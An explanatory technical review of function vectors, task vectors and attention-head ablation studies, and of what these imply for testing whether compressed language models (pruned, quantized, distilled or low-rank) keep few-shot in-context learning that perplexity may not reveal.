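# Function vectors and function-style probes as a test of compressed language models

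## Background: learning from examples, perplexity and model compression

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Running one is expensive, so engineers compress it by deleting some of its numerical weights, storing the weights less precisely, or training a smaller network to reproduce its predictions. They usually check what the compressed model can still do by measuring its perplexity, which shows how well it predicts ordinary text. Some researchers also test the model on small tasks, such as putting a word into capitals or picking the first item of a list, giving it a few worked examples and no instructions. The tasks come from a collection that Todd, Li and colleagues assembled for *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), a study of how models represent tasks internally.

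### Predicting the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, so the loss is zero when that probability is 1 and large when it is close to 0.

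Perplexity turns these losses into a single number. For a text of n tokens,

PPL = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ),

which is the exponential of the average loss. Suppose a text has four tokens and a model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The losses, in natural logarithms, are 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 and 1.39. Their mean is 1.39, and exp(1.39) is 4. On average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing blindly among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

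The formula also shows that perplexity can miss severe damage to a small share of tokens. If compression raises the loss by δ on a fraction f of tokens and leaves the rest unchanged, the average loss rises by fδ and perplexity grows by a factor of exp(fδ). For example, if the probability of one token in a hundred drops from 0.9 to 0.09, δ is about 2.3, the average loss rises by 0.023, and a perplexity of 20 becomes 20.5. If the same drop affects only one token in a thousand, 20 becomes 20.05. In both cases, a model that samples from its own probabilities now gets the affected tokens right about one time in eleven, down from nine in ten. In the one-in-a-hundred case, perplexity would not change at all if the probability of each of the other 99 tokens rose by about 2.4 per cent.

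This happens in real models. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, used a test in which a model must find one entry in a long document. Perplexity on the few answer tokens tracked accuracy closely, while perplexity on all the other tokens had almost no relation to it. In a corpus of ordinary long texts, fewer than 10 per cent of tokens depended strongly on distant context. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved a limiting case for a wide class of models whose task is to copy a string of bits. If such a model copies some endless string with complete certainty, it must copy other strings wrongly even though its average loss on them shrinks towards zero as they get longer. This is because one wrong bit adds only a bounded amount to the total loss, which is then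 divided by the length of the string.

Besides the problem with averaging, perplexity also mixes accuracy with confidence. Veličković and colleagues show this for a model that answers two-way questions with the same confidence every time. A model that is right on 90 per cent of questions and 99 per cent sure of every answer has an average loss of 0.47. A model that is right on 85 per cent and 85 per cent sure has an average loss of 0.42, and so has better perplexity despite being less accurate.

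According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025), lower perplexity on short texts consistently predicts better results on short tasks, and the relation weakens only when the context is long. Fang's evidence comes from prompts of thousands of tokens, whereas a prompt with ten examples of capitalised words is very short. The arithmetic shows that a compressed model could lose an ability without much change in its perplexity, but an experiment is needed to find out whether real compressed models do so on short prompts.

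### Learning from examples in the prompt

Consider a prompt with three lines, shortened from an illustration that Sabry and Belz (2026), in *Budgeted LoRA*, give for this kind of test:

dog → DOG  
house → HOUSE  
river →

A capable model continues with RIVER, even though the prompt doesn't mention capitals and the model's weights don't change. This is usually called in-context learning. Each worked pair is a demonstration, and a prompt with ten of them is a 10-shot prompt. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) made the method famous in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, where they typically gave GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, between 10 and 100 demonstrations. They deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training, though recognition is easy to believe for a task like capitalisation.

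A good few-shot score does not prove that the model inferred anything from how inputs were paired with answers. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the answers in the demonstrations with random ones. Accuracy hardly fell on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks, across twelve models including GPT-3. The demonstrations still helped, mostly by showing which answers were possible, what the inputs looked like and how to format a reply. Such help is of little use with *river*, whose answer appears nowhere in the prompt. A good score is weaker evidence on a task such as "choose the first item", since a model that copies any item from the list will sometimes be right.

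In-context learning also has a second, quite different measure. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the difference between a model's loss on the 500th token of a text and its loss on the 50th. This measure includes every effect of earlier text on later predictions, from the topic to the names of the characters, and doesn't require choosing a task. Few-shot accuracy covers much less but shows which task the model can do. Compression may not affect both measures in the same way, and the studies that use the function-vector tasks report few-shot accuracy.

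### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something and adds the result, so that each position in the text carries a running activation to which every layer contributes. Todd and colleagues write this for the last position in a prompt as

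h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + m(ℓ) + Σⱼ a(ℓ, j),

where h(ℓ) is the running activation after layer ℓ, m(ℓ) is the output of that layer's feed-forward part and a(ℓ, j) is the output of its jth attention head. After the final layer the model converts the activation at the last position into probabilities for the next token. GPT-J, a model with six billion weights that features heavily in their work, has 28 layers with 16 heads each, or 448 heads in all.

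A feed-forward layer works on one position at a time, and only attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one. In the prompt above, the model makes its prediction at the last arrow. The word *river* and the evidence about capitals sit at earlier positions, so both have to reach the arrow through attention heads. Researchers who want to know how a model does a few-shot task therefore look at the heads first. A function vector is a sum of the average outputs of a handful of heads.

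When a token A recurs in a text, an induction head raises the probability of B, the token that followed A earlier. Olsson and colleagues identify such heads by feeding a model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row and checking that the head attends to the token that came next the first time and that its output makes that token more likely. This kind of literal copying cannot produce RIVER, because RIVER has not occurred before.

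### Four ways to compress a model

Most of a transformer's weights are in large matrices, several per layer, in the attention heads and feed-forward parts. Most of the work of running the model is multiplying vectors by these matrices, and each family of compression methods has a different way of reducing the resources this takes.

Pruning removes weights, in practice by setting them to zero. In unstructured pruning, the zeros can fall anywhere in a matrix. N:M pruning allows at most N non-zero weights in each run of M, such as two in every four. *Compressing LLMs* (Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues, 2023) tests both forms. Structured pruning removes whole units, such as heads or layers. Scattered zeros save no time unless the hardware and software can skip them. Removing whole units speeds up the model but considerably harms its performance, which is why unstructured and N:M pruning have become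 the most common kinds, according to *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026). A typical experiment sets half of the weights to zero.

Quantization keeps every weight but stores it in fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values and a 4-bit number only 16, so the method amounts to careful rounding. Popular methods such as GPTQ and AWQ store the weights in 4 bits and leave the activations at 16, while SmoothQuant stores both in 8. For the same reduction in size, quantization tends to harm a model less than pruning does. *Compression Trinity* (Mozaffari, 2026) found that pruning Meta's LLaMA-2-7B to half its size lost significantly more accuracy than quantizing it to a quarter.

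Distillation trains a new model, the student, to match the output probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, introduced the term and explained why probabilities teach more than correct answers alone. An image classifier gives a picture of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck and a far tinier chance of being a carrot, and the ratio between those two mistakes carries information about how the classifier generalises. To bring out such small differences they divide the model's raw scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities, which flattens the distribution. The student usually trains on ordinary prediction as well. Sabry and Belz use the loss

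L = λ · L(teacher) + (1 − λ) · L(text).

The first part is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, with both at temperature τ. Multiplying it by τ² keeps its weight in training steady when the temperature changes. The second part, L(text), is the average next-token loss, whose exponential is perplexity on the training text. In the main experiments λ is 0.8 and τ is 3, so the first part has most of the weight. Both parts are averages over every token of ordinary text. The arithmetic of rare tokens therefore applies to training too, and an ability that ordinary text rarely requires contributes little to the loss.

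Low-rank replacement swaps one large matrix for two thin ones. Singular value decomposition, a standard method from linear algebra, splits a matrix into components and ranks them by size. Keeping only the largest k components turns an m × n matrix into the product of an m × k matrix and a k × n matrix. *Dobi-SVD* (2025) gives the ratio of the new size to the old as k(m + n) / (mn), which is 21 per cent for a 768 × 3,072 matrix with a rank k of 128. Above a rank of 614, the two thin matrices would hold more numbers than the original. Methods differ in what they try to preserve, and those that *SVD-LLM V2* (2025) reviews aim to keep a layer's outputs on sample inputs close to the original outputs, which matters more than keeping the weights close.

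LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, uses the same thin matrices for a different purpose, which causes confusion. To adapt a large model to a new task with fewer resources, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze the original matrix W and train only a low-rank addition BA, so that the layer computes Wx + BAx. For GPT-3 this shrank the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, but running the adapted model still takes the full 350 gigabytes because it still needs W. Adding BA into W beforehand gives a matrix of the original size, which takes as much computation to run as before, while keeping the two separate takes slightly more. Ordinary LoRA therefore reduces the resources needed for training but not for inference, the running of the finished model. To save resources at inference, a method has to remove at least part of W, and Sabry and Belz designed Budgeted LoRA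 to do that during distillation.

### What "higher-level behaviour" means

Sabry and Belz report that their compressed models keep more accuracy on nineteen function-style tasks than models distilled with ordinary LoRA, and they describe what the models retain as a class of "higher-level behavior". Here the phrase chiefly means picking up a simple rule from the demonstrations in the prompt, such as capitalising a word, taking the last item or giving the next item in a sequence. This behaviour is higher-level almost only in that it goes beyond fitting the statistics of ordinary text, although the phrase suggests planning, judgement or long chains of reasoning.

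This sense is narrow even by the standards of compression research. Von Rad and colleagues use more than forty datasets to test compressed models on factual knowledge, multi-step reasoning, several languages, instruction following, truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics. A model could capitalise *river* correctly every time and still fail at any of these. The small tasks are useful because their rules are simple enough to state exactly, they require little factual knowledge, and researchers already know something about the attention heads involved. If two compressed models have nearly the same perplexity and one scores higher on such tasks, it may have kept more of the ability to infer a rule from examples, or only an easier shortcut that earns the same score.

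## Activation interventions: how function vectors were found and what they establish

Todd and colleagues assembled their small tasks to test whether, when a prompt demonstrates a task, a model's activations contain something that represents the task itself, apart from the particular words in the prompt. They changed activations while a model was running and measured how its output changed, because a difference in activations between antonym prompts and translation prompts might have no influence on the answer.

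In their first attempt, they ran GPT-J on many prompts that demonstrate antonyms, recorded the running activation at the last token after a given layer, and averaged the recordings. They then gave the model a new word in a zero-shot prompt, which contains no demonstrations, and added the average to the activation at its last token. When they added it at layer 12, GPT-J produced the opposite of the new word 24.3 per cent of the time. A whole activation mixes the contributions of every head and feed-forward layer up to that point, so they next looked for the heads that matter.

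### Finding the heads

Here is an antonym prompt, cut from ten demonstrations to three and with arrows in place of the "Q:" and "A:" labels in the original:

hot → cold  
fast → slow  
early → late  
big →

For each task, Todd and colleagues ran 100 ten-shot prompts of this kind, using only prompts on which the model's top answer was correct. For every head j in every layer ℓ, they averaged the head's output at the last token:

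ā(ℓ, j) = (1/|P|) · Σ a(ℓ, j | p),

where the sum runs over the prompts p in the task's set P. The query word changes from one antonym prompt to the next, so whatever a head contributes about *big* in particular should largely average out. What remains is what the prompts have in common, which includes the relation between opposites but also the question-and-answer format.

They also needed prompts on which the model would probably fail, and made them by matching each input with a random answer:

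hot → late  
fast → cold  
early → slow  
big →

The words and the format are the same as before, but the pairs no longer follow a rule that leads to *small*. While the model processes this prompt, the researchers replace the output of a single head at the last token with that head's average from the correct antonym prompts. The rise in the probability of the right answer is the head's causal indirect effect:

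CIE(ℓ, j) = P(small | shuffled prompt, with a(ℓ, j) set to ā(ℓ, j)) − P(small | shuffled prompt).

If the replacement raises the probability of *small* from 0.10 to 0.15, say, the effect on this prompt is 0.05. They measured the effect of each of GPT-J's 448 heads on 25 shuffled prompts per task, then averaged within each task and across the set of tasks T:

AIE(ℓ, j) = (1/|T|) · Σₜ [mean of CIE(ℓ, j) over the shuffled prompts for task t].

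For GPT-J, T contains 18 tasks. Given ten demonstrations, the model does better on each task than it would by always giving the most common answer. The heads with the largest average effects are mostly in the early-middle layers, and the strongest raises the probability of the right answer by only about 0.053.

They kept the ten GPT-J heads with the largest averages, because adding more heads helped little for most tasks. Larger models needed more heads, up to 100 in the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. On few-shot prompts, the ten GPT-J heads attend mainly to the answers in the demonstrations. Three of them also pass the test for induction heads on repeated random tokens, but several others do not.

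The function vector is the sum of the ten averages:

v = Σ ā(ℓ, j), over the ten selected heads.

The same ten heads serve every task. The antonym vector differs from the English–French vector because the heads have different average outputs on the two kinds of prompt. To test the antonym vector, the researchers give GPT-J the word *big* alone, in the usual format, and add v to the activation at the last token after layer 9:

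h′(9) = h(9) + v.

The later layers then run as usual. Nothing in this prompt hints at opposites, so if the model tends to answer *small* only when v is added, the vector is the cause. Outputs of heads from different layers can be added at a single layer because all heads write into the same running activation. Adding each head's average at its own layer instead worked about as well on most tasks.

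### Accuracy with and without the vector

The collection has more than 40 tasks, each either extractive or abstractive. In an extractive task, the model has to pick the answer out of the prompt, for example the first or last item of a list, the only fruit among animals, or the person named in a sentence. In an abstractive task, the answer does not appear in the prompt. The main results cover six abstractive tasks: antonyms, capitalising a word, capitals of countries, English to French, present to past tense, and singular to plural. The table gives average accuracy over these six, in per cent.

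| Model | Shuffled prompt | Shuffled prompt + vector | Zero-shot prompt | Zero-shot prompt + vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion weights) | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

These percentages count only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten proper demonstrations. GPT-J's 57.5 per cent is therefore the share of its normal few-shot performance that the vector recovers on its own, not its overall accuracy on the tasks, although Todd and colleagues found similar effects when they included all queries. Under the same conditions, adding the average of the whole activation recovered only 9.5 per cent. The whole activation is a much larger sum, so this suggests that the ten heads supply most of what is useful in it.

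The shuffled prompts pair inputs with the wrong answers, yet GPT-J still gets 39.1 per cent of the queries right without an added function vector, and Llama 2 gets more than half. This fits the finding of Min and colleagues that random answers in the demonstrations often do little harm. The zero-shot prompts are the stricter test, because the words of a shuffled prompt already show what kind of answer to give.

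The effect varies widely by task. In one set of zero-shot runs on GPT-J, the vector recovered 83.2 per cent for capital cities, 70.5 for capitalisation and 48.2 for antonyms, but only 19.7 for past tenses. It had little effect on synonyms, the sentiment of film reviews, athletes' sports, or changing a word's first letter to lower case. Across 34 further tasks of both kinds, the zero-shot average was 46.1 per cent for GPT-J and 74.2 for the large Llama 2. A model can evidently do a task from demonstrations even when this method yields a poor vector for it. The method may cause part of the shortfall, because for past tenses, adding each head's average at its own layer worked better than adding the sum at one layer.

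Todd and colleagues also tested the vectors in prompts unlike those used to extract them. Across 20 other ways of labelling and separating the question and answer, adding the vector raised GPT-J's average zero-shot accuracy from 6.2 to 40.0 per cent. They also put query words into ordinary sentences, added the vector at the end of the sentence and at each token the model then generated, and checked whether the right answer appeared within five tokens. After the words *When I think of the word "x", it usually means*, GPT-J produced an antonym 0.3 per cent of the time without the vector and 67.7 per cent of the time with it. For example, with the vector it defined *limitless* as "finite". In a sentence that called for a synonym, the model with the vector still produced an antonym 52.7 per cent of the time. The English–French vector sometimes made the model continue in French after translating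 the word, which suggests that the vector contains more than the one-word task.

### More than a list of likely words

A function vector might produce these results without representing the task. The capital-city vector, for example, could just raise the probability of *Paris*, *London* and *Moscow*, and the model might then often produce the right one. To test this, Todd and colleagues passed each function vector directly through the model's last step, which turns an activation into token probabilities. The capital-city vector yielded city names, and the past-tense vector yielded past-tense verbs. The antonym vector gave words such as *lesser*, *wrong* and *negate*, which suggest reversal but are rarely the answer, and the translation vector gave nonsense.

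They then built substitute vectors that produce the same token probabilities through that last step. A substitute that matched the antonym vector's top 100 tokens got 4.8 per cent of zero-shot antonyms right, against 48.2 per cent for the original. Matching all 50,000 or so tokens raised this to 39.6 per cent. For capital cities, matching the top 100 tokens gave 58.1 per cent, so a list of likely answers explains part of the vector's effect on that task, but much less of the effect on antonyms.

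The antonym function vector works in both directions, from *big* to *small* and from *small* to *big*. This also rules out the vector being a fixed offset between word meanings. If adding an offset v took each word to the other, adding it twice would lead back to the starting word, so 2v = 0 and v = 0. The model must therefore do something further with the function vector.

The results by layer support the same conclusion. The effect is strongest when the vector is added in the early and middle layers, and it falls sharply about two thirds of the way through the network. If the vector raised the probability of the answers directly, it should work at least as well near the output, where fewer layers remain to interfere with it. So the later layers evidently have to carry out the task, by combining the vector with the query word. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector acts as a reference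 to a function, somewhat as a program can refer to a procedure without containing its steps.

They also tested whether vectors combine. Given the list *Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France*, a model might copy the first item, copy the last, or name the capital of the first. From the vectors for these three tasks they calculated one for a fourth, naming the capital of the last country:

v(last, capital) = v(last, copy) + v(first, capital) − v(first, copy).

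In GPT-J, the calculated vector was right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the vector extracted from demonstrations of that fourth task and 32 per cent for a prompt with ten demonstrations. Other combinations went badly. For translating the last item into French, the calculated vector was right 6 per cent of the time, the extracted vector 16 per cent and the ten-demonstration prompt 45 per cent. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the calculated capital-city vector was right 37 per cent of the time and the extracted one 73 per cent. Choosing an item and transforming it are therefore separable in some cases, but the arithmetic does not work in general.

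### Task vectors, found at the same time

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) independently reached a similar result in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, which appeared online the same day as Todd and colleagues' paper, according to the latter. They run a prompt that ends in a dummy query, such as *plum*, and record the whole activation at the final arrow after some middle layer, without choosing heads. They use a dummy so that the recording contains nothing about the real query. They then give the model only the real query and an arrow, and replace the arrow's activation at that layer with the recording, which they call a task vector.

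The experiment covered 18 tasks with single-token answers and seven models with between 2.8 and 30 billion weights. With the activation replaced, accuracy was about 80 to 90 per cent of its few-shot level, compared with 10 to 20 per cent with neither demonstrations nor a vector. In GPT-J, replacing the activation raised accuracy at capitalising a letter from 0 to 94 per cent, compared with 100 per cent with demonstrations. Accuracy at giving antonyms rose from 43 to 68 per cent, compared with 78 per cent with demonstrations.

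These figures are much higher than the 9.5 per cent Todd and colleagues got from whole activations, but the two procedures differ in several ways. Hendel and colleagues overwrite the activation instead of adding to it, and they choose the best layer for each model on separate data. Their results show that the information is present in the activation at the chosen layer. The sum over heads locates much of it in about 2 per cent of GPT-J's heads, which matters for testing whether compression has damaged the parts involved.

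Hendel and colleagues also tested task vectors that conflicted with the demonstrations. When the demonstrations turned verbs into the past tense but the inserted vector was for *-ing* forms, the model produced the *-ing* form 95 per cent of the time. When the demonstrations chose the last letter of a list but the vector was for choosing the first, it produced the first letter 78 per cent of the time. The second result is weaker evidence because some models tend to choose the first letter even without demonstrations. LLaMA with 7 billion weights does so 87 per cent of the time, whereas none of the seven models ever produces the *-ing* form without demonstrations.

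### What the vector contains

Both papers take the vector as given. Work from 2025 and 2026 has examined how demonstrations produce it and to what extent it represents the task.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, took the function vector of a single prompt apart, mainly in Google's small Gemma 2 model. They blocked attention so that the last token could draw on only one demonstration and the query, and recorded the vector that resulted. After doing this for each demonstration in turn, they fitted the full vector as a weighted sum of the parts:

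v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ.

The fit was close, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 that they are at right angles). Adding the fitted sum to zero-shot prompts recovered most of the original vector's effect on accuracy.

The weights depend partly on how informative a demonstration is. In a past-tense task, *put → put* fits both "give the past tense" and "copy the word", while *go → went* fits only the first. When Wang and colleagues mixed ambiguous and unambiguous pairs, the function-vector heads attended more to the unambiguous ones. In one past-tense test with ten pairs, the three unambiguous pairs received 32 per cent of the heads' attention to the demonstrations when the model processed each pair in isolation, and 61 per cent when later pairs could draw on earlier ones. This is good evidence that the heads respond to what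 the pairs reveal about the rule, at least when the pairs conflict. On ordinary prompts, attention depended mostly on position, with later demonstrations receiving more.

There is less support for the claim that a function vector represents the task apart from the prompt. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted vectors for seven relations, including antonyms, from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They used open-ended prompts in English, open-ended prompts in another language, and multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly orthogonal to those from multiple-choice questions.

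In their steering test, the prompt mixed antonym pairs with English–French pairs and ended with *salty*. The largest Llama model favoured the French translation and gave *sweet* a probability of 2 per cent. Adding an antonym vector from open-ended English prompts raised that by 56 percentage points. A vector from French prompts instead favoured fragments of French antonyms, and one from multiple-choice questions mostly favoured an opening bracket, which comes before the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Averaging over antonym prompts had kept their shared format as well as the antonym relation.

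Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads whose outputs group prompts by relation, regardless of format. These heads were almost entirely different from the function-vector heads, and the top five of each kind did not overlap in any of the four models. Vectors from the relation-grouping heads raised the probability of *sweet* whichever format they came from, but had very little effect on zero-shot prompts. The heads that represent "opposite" most consistently are therefore not the ones that make the model perform the task. When the researchers patched outputs from one format into prompts of another, they found the same function-vector heads as before, so the heads stay the same across formats but their outputs change.

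Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, seems to contradict this. He tested 12 tasks in six models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using eight prompt wordings per task, and found that vectors taken from one wording worked almost as well with others. In the base version of Llama 3.1, antonym vectors were 73.8 per cent accurate with their own wording and 74.4 per cent with others. But all his wordings were open-ended and named the task, as in *The opposite of X is*, so a vector had less to supply than one added to a bare word. The two studies are compatible if vectors still work when the phrasing changes but not when the form of the answer does.

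He applied the model's last step to the activations at every layer of a zero-shot prompt, a technique known as the logit lens, and checked whether the right answer was among the top ten tokens. His main finding was that in 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, a vector steered the model successfully even though the answer appeared in the top ten in fewer than 10 per cent of cases at every layer. For capital cities in the base Llama model, steering reached 88.0 per cent, while the logit lens never exceeded 5.6 per cent. A small neural network trained to read the activations recovered the answer in five of the ten combinations but failed in the rest.

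The vectors also decoded into incoherent tokens, even those that steered with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Nadaf takes this to mean that they encode instructions for a computation rather than the answer. This agrees with Todd and colleagues' conclusion but does not replicate their study, because Nadaf's vectors are differences between whole activations with and without demonstrations, and he reports the best result over many layers and steering strengths. The results also differ in one case, since the capital-city vector in the original study did decode into capitals.

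A single vector also cannot express some tasks. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector works like one demonstration, blended from all those in the prompt. For a simplified transformer without the usual non-linear steps, they derive that one demonstration can specify only a rank-one matrix W, whose outputs all lie on a single line. Suppose the task is to swap cases, so that *a* becomes *A* and *A* becomes *a*. If x and y are the vectors for the two letters, the task requires y = Wx and x = Wy. Both outputs lie on the same line, so y = cx for some number c. Then x = Wy = cWx = cy = c²x, so c must be 1 or −1. A rank-one matrix can therefore swap two vectors only if they are identical or exact opposites.

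A real model shows much the same pattern. With ten demonstrations, LLaMA 7B swapped the case of letters perfectly. With a single task vector of the kind Hendel and colleagues use, it was 91 per cent accurate at turning lowercase letters into capitals and 99 per cent at the reverse, but only 55 per cent when the task mixed the two. In the mixed task it could still produce the right letter, but its choice of case was close to random. The task vector still worked for copying, at 98 per cent, and for antonyms, at 73 per cent against 83 with demonstrations, as one would expect if the model treats opposites roughly as a change of sign.

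The evidence from other mixed tasks is less clear, because ordinary few-shot accuracy falls on them as well. When the model had to switch verbs between present and past tense, accuracy was 52 per cent with demonstrations and 33 per cent with the vector. Dong and colleagues did not test the sum of selected heads' outputs, so their result may not hold for function vectors in the narrower sense. The case-swapping result still shows that a model can use demonstrations to do a task that one vector at one position fails to convey.

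### Intervention and accuracy

All of these findings come from changing or reading a model's activations. The accuracy tests for compressed models, including the nineteen-task version that Sabry and Belz use, have the same tasks but no intervention. A researcher gives the model ten-shot prompts and counts how often its answers are correct. This measures the model's behaviour, which several different internal mechanisms could produce.

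Todd and colleagues used few-shot accuracy to choose which tasks and prompts to study, then used patching to gather evidence about mechanism. Some of the behaviour they and others recorded doesn't require inference from demonstrations. In Hendel and colleagues' results, for example, LLaMA 30B gives the first letter of a list 96 per cent of the time without any demonstrations. A compressed model could score almost perfectly on that task even after losing every function-vector head.

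Accuracy can also miss an effect that patching or steering reveals, because it measures only whether the answer is right. When Todd and colleagues added the English–French vector to a prompt with the word *wolf*, GPT-J answered incorrectly, but the probability of the first part of *loup*, the correct translation, rose several hundredfold.

A fall in accuracy is just as hard to interpret. The function-vector heads supply information about the task in the early and middle layers, and later layers use it to work out the answer. Accuracy would drop whether compression damaged the heads or only the later layers. To tell these cases apart in a distilled model, a researcher would have to repeat the patching on that model, since its function-vector heads may not be in the same places as its teacher's. Even then, patching shows only that a head's output can help the model do the task on a prompt where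 it would otherwise tend to fail. Researchers test whether the model needs that head on an ordinary prompt by removing it.

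## Head-removal experiments: which parts of a model these tasks depend on

To remove, or ablate, a head, researchers overwrite its output while the model runs, leaving the weights unchanged. They may replace the output with zeros, the head's average output over many prompts, or its output on a different prompt. Zeros are simple but can give later layers an input unlike anything they received in training, so many researchers prefer averages.

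Unlike patching, which adds information about the task, ablation takes information away on a prompt that the model can handle. The more accuracy falls when certain heads are removed, the more the model appears to depend on them. Removing almost any part of a model can do some harm, so the usual control is to remove the same number of heads at random. If accuracy falls from 60 to 40 per cent without the chosen heads and from 60 to 57 without random ones, only the 17-point difference between the two results is evidence about the chosen heads in particular.

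### What removal can hide

A small drop in performance doesn't prove that the removed heads did little, because other parts of the model may compensate. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), after researchers removed one layer of attention heads, a later layer appeared to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes a similar effect for single heads in Pythia-1B, a model with a billion weights. When researchers removed a head in the later layers, the rest of the model often made up for part of the loss.

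"Taking over" suggests that backup parts switch on when something breaks. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) proposes a simpler explanation, that some later parts counteract earlier ones all the time. Suppose a head adds 2 to the score of the right answer, and a later unit always responds by subtracting 0.5. Removing the head also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by 1.5 rather than 2, as if something had repaired a quarter of the damage. A single removal can't distinguish the two explanations, so Ahmad and colleagues gradually weakened the signal from a few important neurons in four models that judged statements true or false. Of 81 later units, 68 responded reliably, and their responses followed roughly straight lines, without the sudden onset that a backup would show. Under either explanation, removing a head understates its contribution.

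Heads that carry task information can also oppose each other. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three Pythia models four demonstrations of a hidden rule for labelling pairs of numbers A or B. Among the candidate function-vector heads, one group supported the right label and another suppressed it. In the 410-million-parameter model, on one family of rules, removing the supporting group lowered the log-probability advantage of the right label by 0.25. Removing the suppressing group raised it by 0.29 and increased accuracy from 54.6 to 61.4 per cent. Removing both groups barely changed the advantage, so testing only the combined set would have suggested that these heads didn't matter.

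On the other family of rules, removing both groups from the same model lowered the average advantage of the right label by 0.14 but raised accuracy by 8.4 points. Accuracy depends only on whether the right label is ahead, so small changes on examples where the labels are nearly tied can affect it more than large changes elsewhere.

A large fall in accuracy is also ambiguous, because the disabled heads may be needed to carry out the task rather than to identify it. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested Google's Gemma 2 2B on a task in which the last of three items repeats the first. Adding a function vector to prompts without demonstrations raised accuracy from 1 to 86 per cent. When the researchers also disabled nine heads that read out the answer, accuracy with the vector was only 13 per cent. The model still received the information about the rule but could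 usually no longer use it to produce the right answer.

### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Induction heads were long the leading explanation for in-context learning, and function-vector heads are a more recent competing explanation. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, using twelve models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

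Each head received two scores. The induction score was the average attention the head paid to the token to be copied, over 1,000 runs of the test with repeated random tokens. The function-vector score came from the patching procedure of Todd and colleagues, applied to 37 tasks with 100 ten-shot prompts per task. The top 2 per cent of heads on each score were then selected.

In seven of the twelve models, no head was in both the top induction set and the top function-vector set, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. The two scores are still correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads rank at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Training may partly explain this. In the Pythia models, induction heads appear after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000, and many function-vector heads start out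 with high induction scores that later decline. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

Because of this correlation, removing the strongest induction heads also removes some heads that behave like function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran a second version of each ablation, in which they removed induction heads but spared the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads, and vice versa. They removed between 1 and 20 per cent of all heads by replacing each removed head's output with its average. They used 26 of the 37 tasks to score the heads and measured accuracy on the other 11 plus 8 new ones, so that no task was used for both. These 19 tasks are not the same 19 as Sabry and Belz's function-style tasks.

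In the first version, removing either induction heads or function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, and removing function-vector heads lowered it the most. In the second, removing induction heads had little more effect than removing random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially. Replacing the removed heads' outputs with zeros, or with the outputs of other heads, led to the same conclusion. This is good evidence that few-shot accuracy in larger models depends mainly on function-vector heads, and that earlier studies attributed some of the effect of these heads to induction heads.

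The gap widens with model size, and in the 70-million-parameter model the two kinds of head had similar effects. A small student distilled from a large teacher might therefore do the same tasks with a different mix of heads.

### Token loss depends on the heads differently

Yin and Steinhardt also tested how the ablations changed an older measure of in-context learning from Olsson and colleagues, the difference between a model's loss on the 50th token of a text and its loss on the 500th. The order reversed in models with more than 345 million parameters, where removing induction heads reduced this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap between the two effects narrowed in larger models.

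This suggests how compression could affect loss and few-shot accuracy differently. If it damaged function-vector heads and spared induction heads, the model could still benefit from a long text almost as much as before, yet do worse at learning a task from examples. However, that benefit is measured as the difference between two losses, whereas perplexity depends on their overall level. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 on the 50th token and 2.6 on the 500th. If removing some heads raises both by 0.2, the difference is still 0.4, but perplexity is 22 per cent higher.

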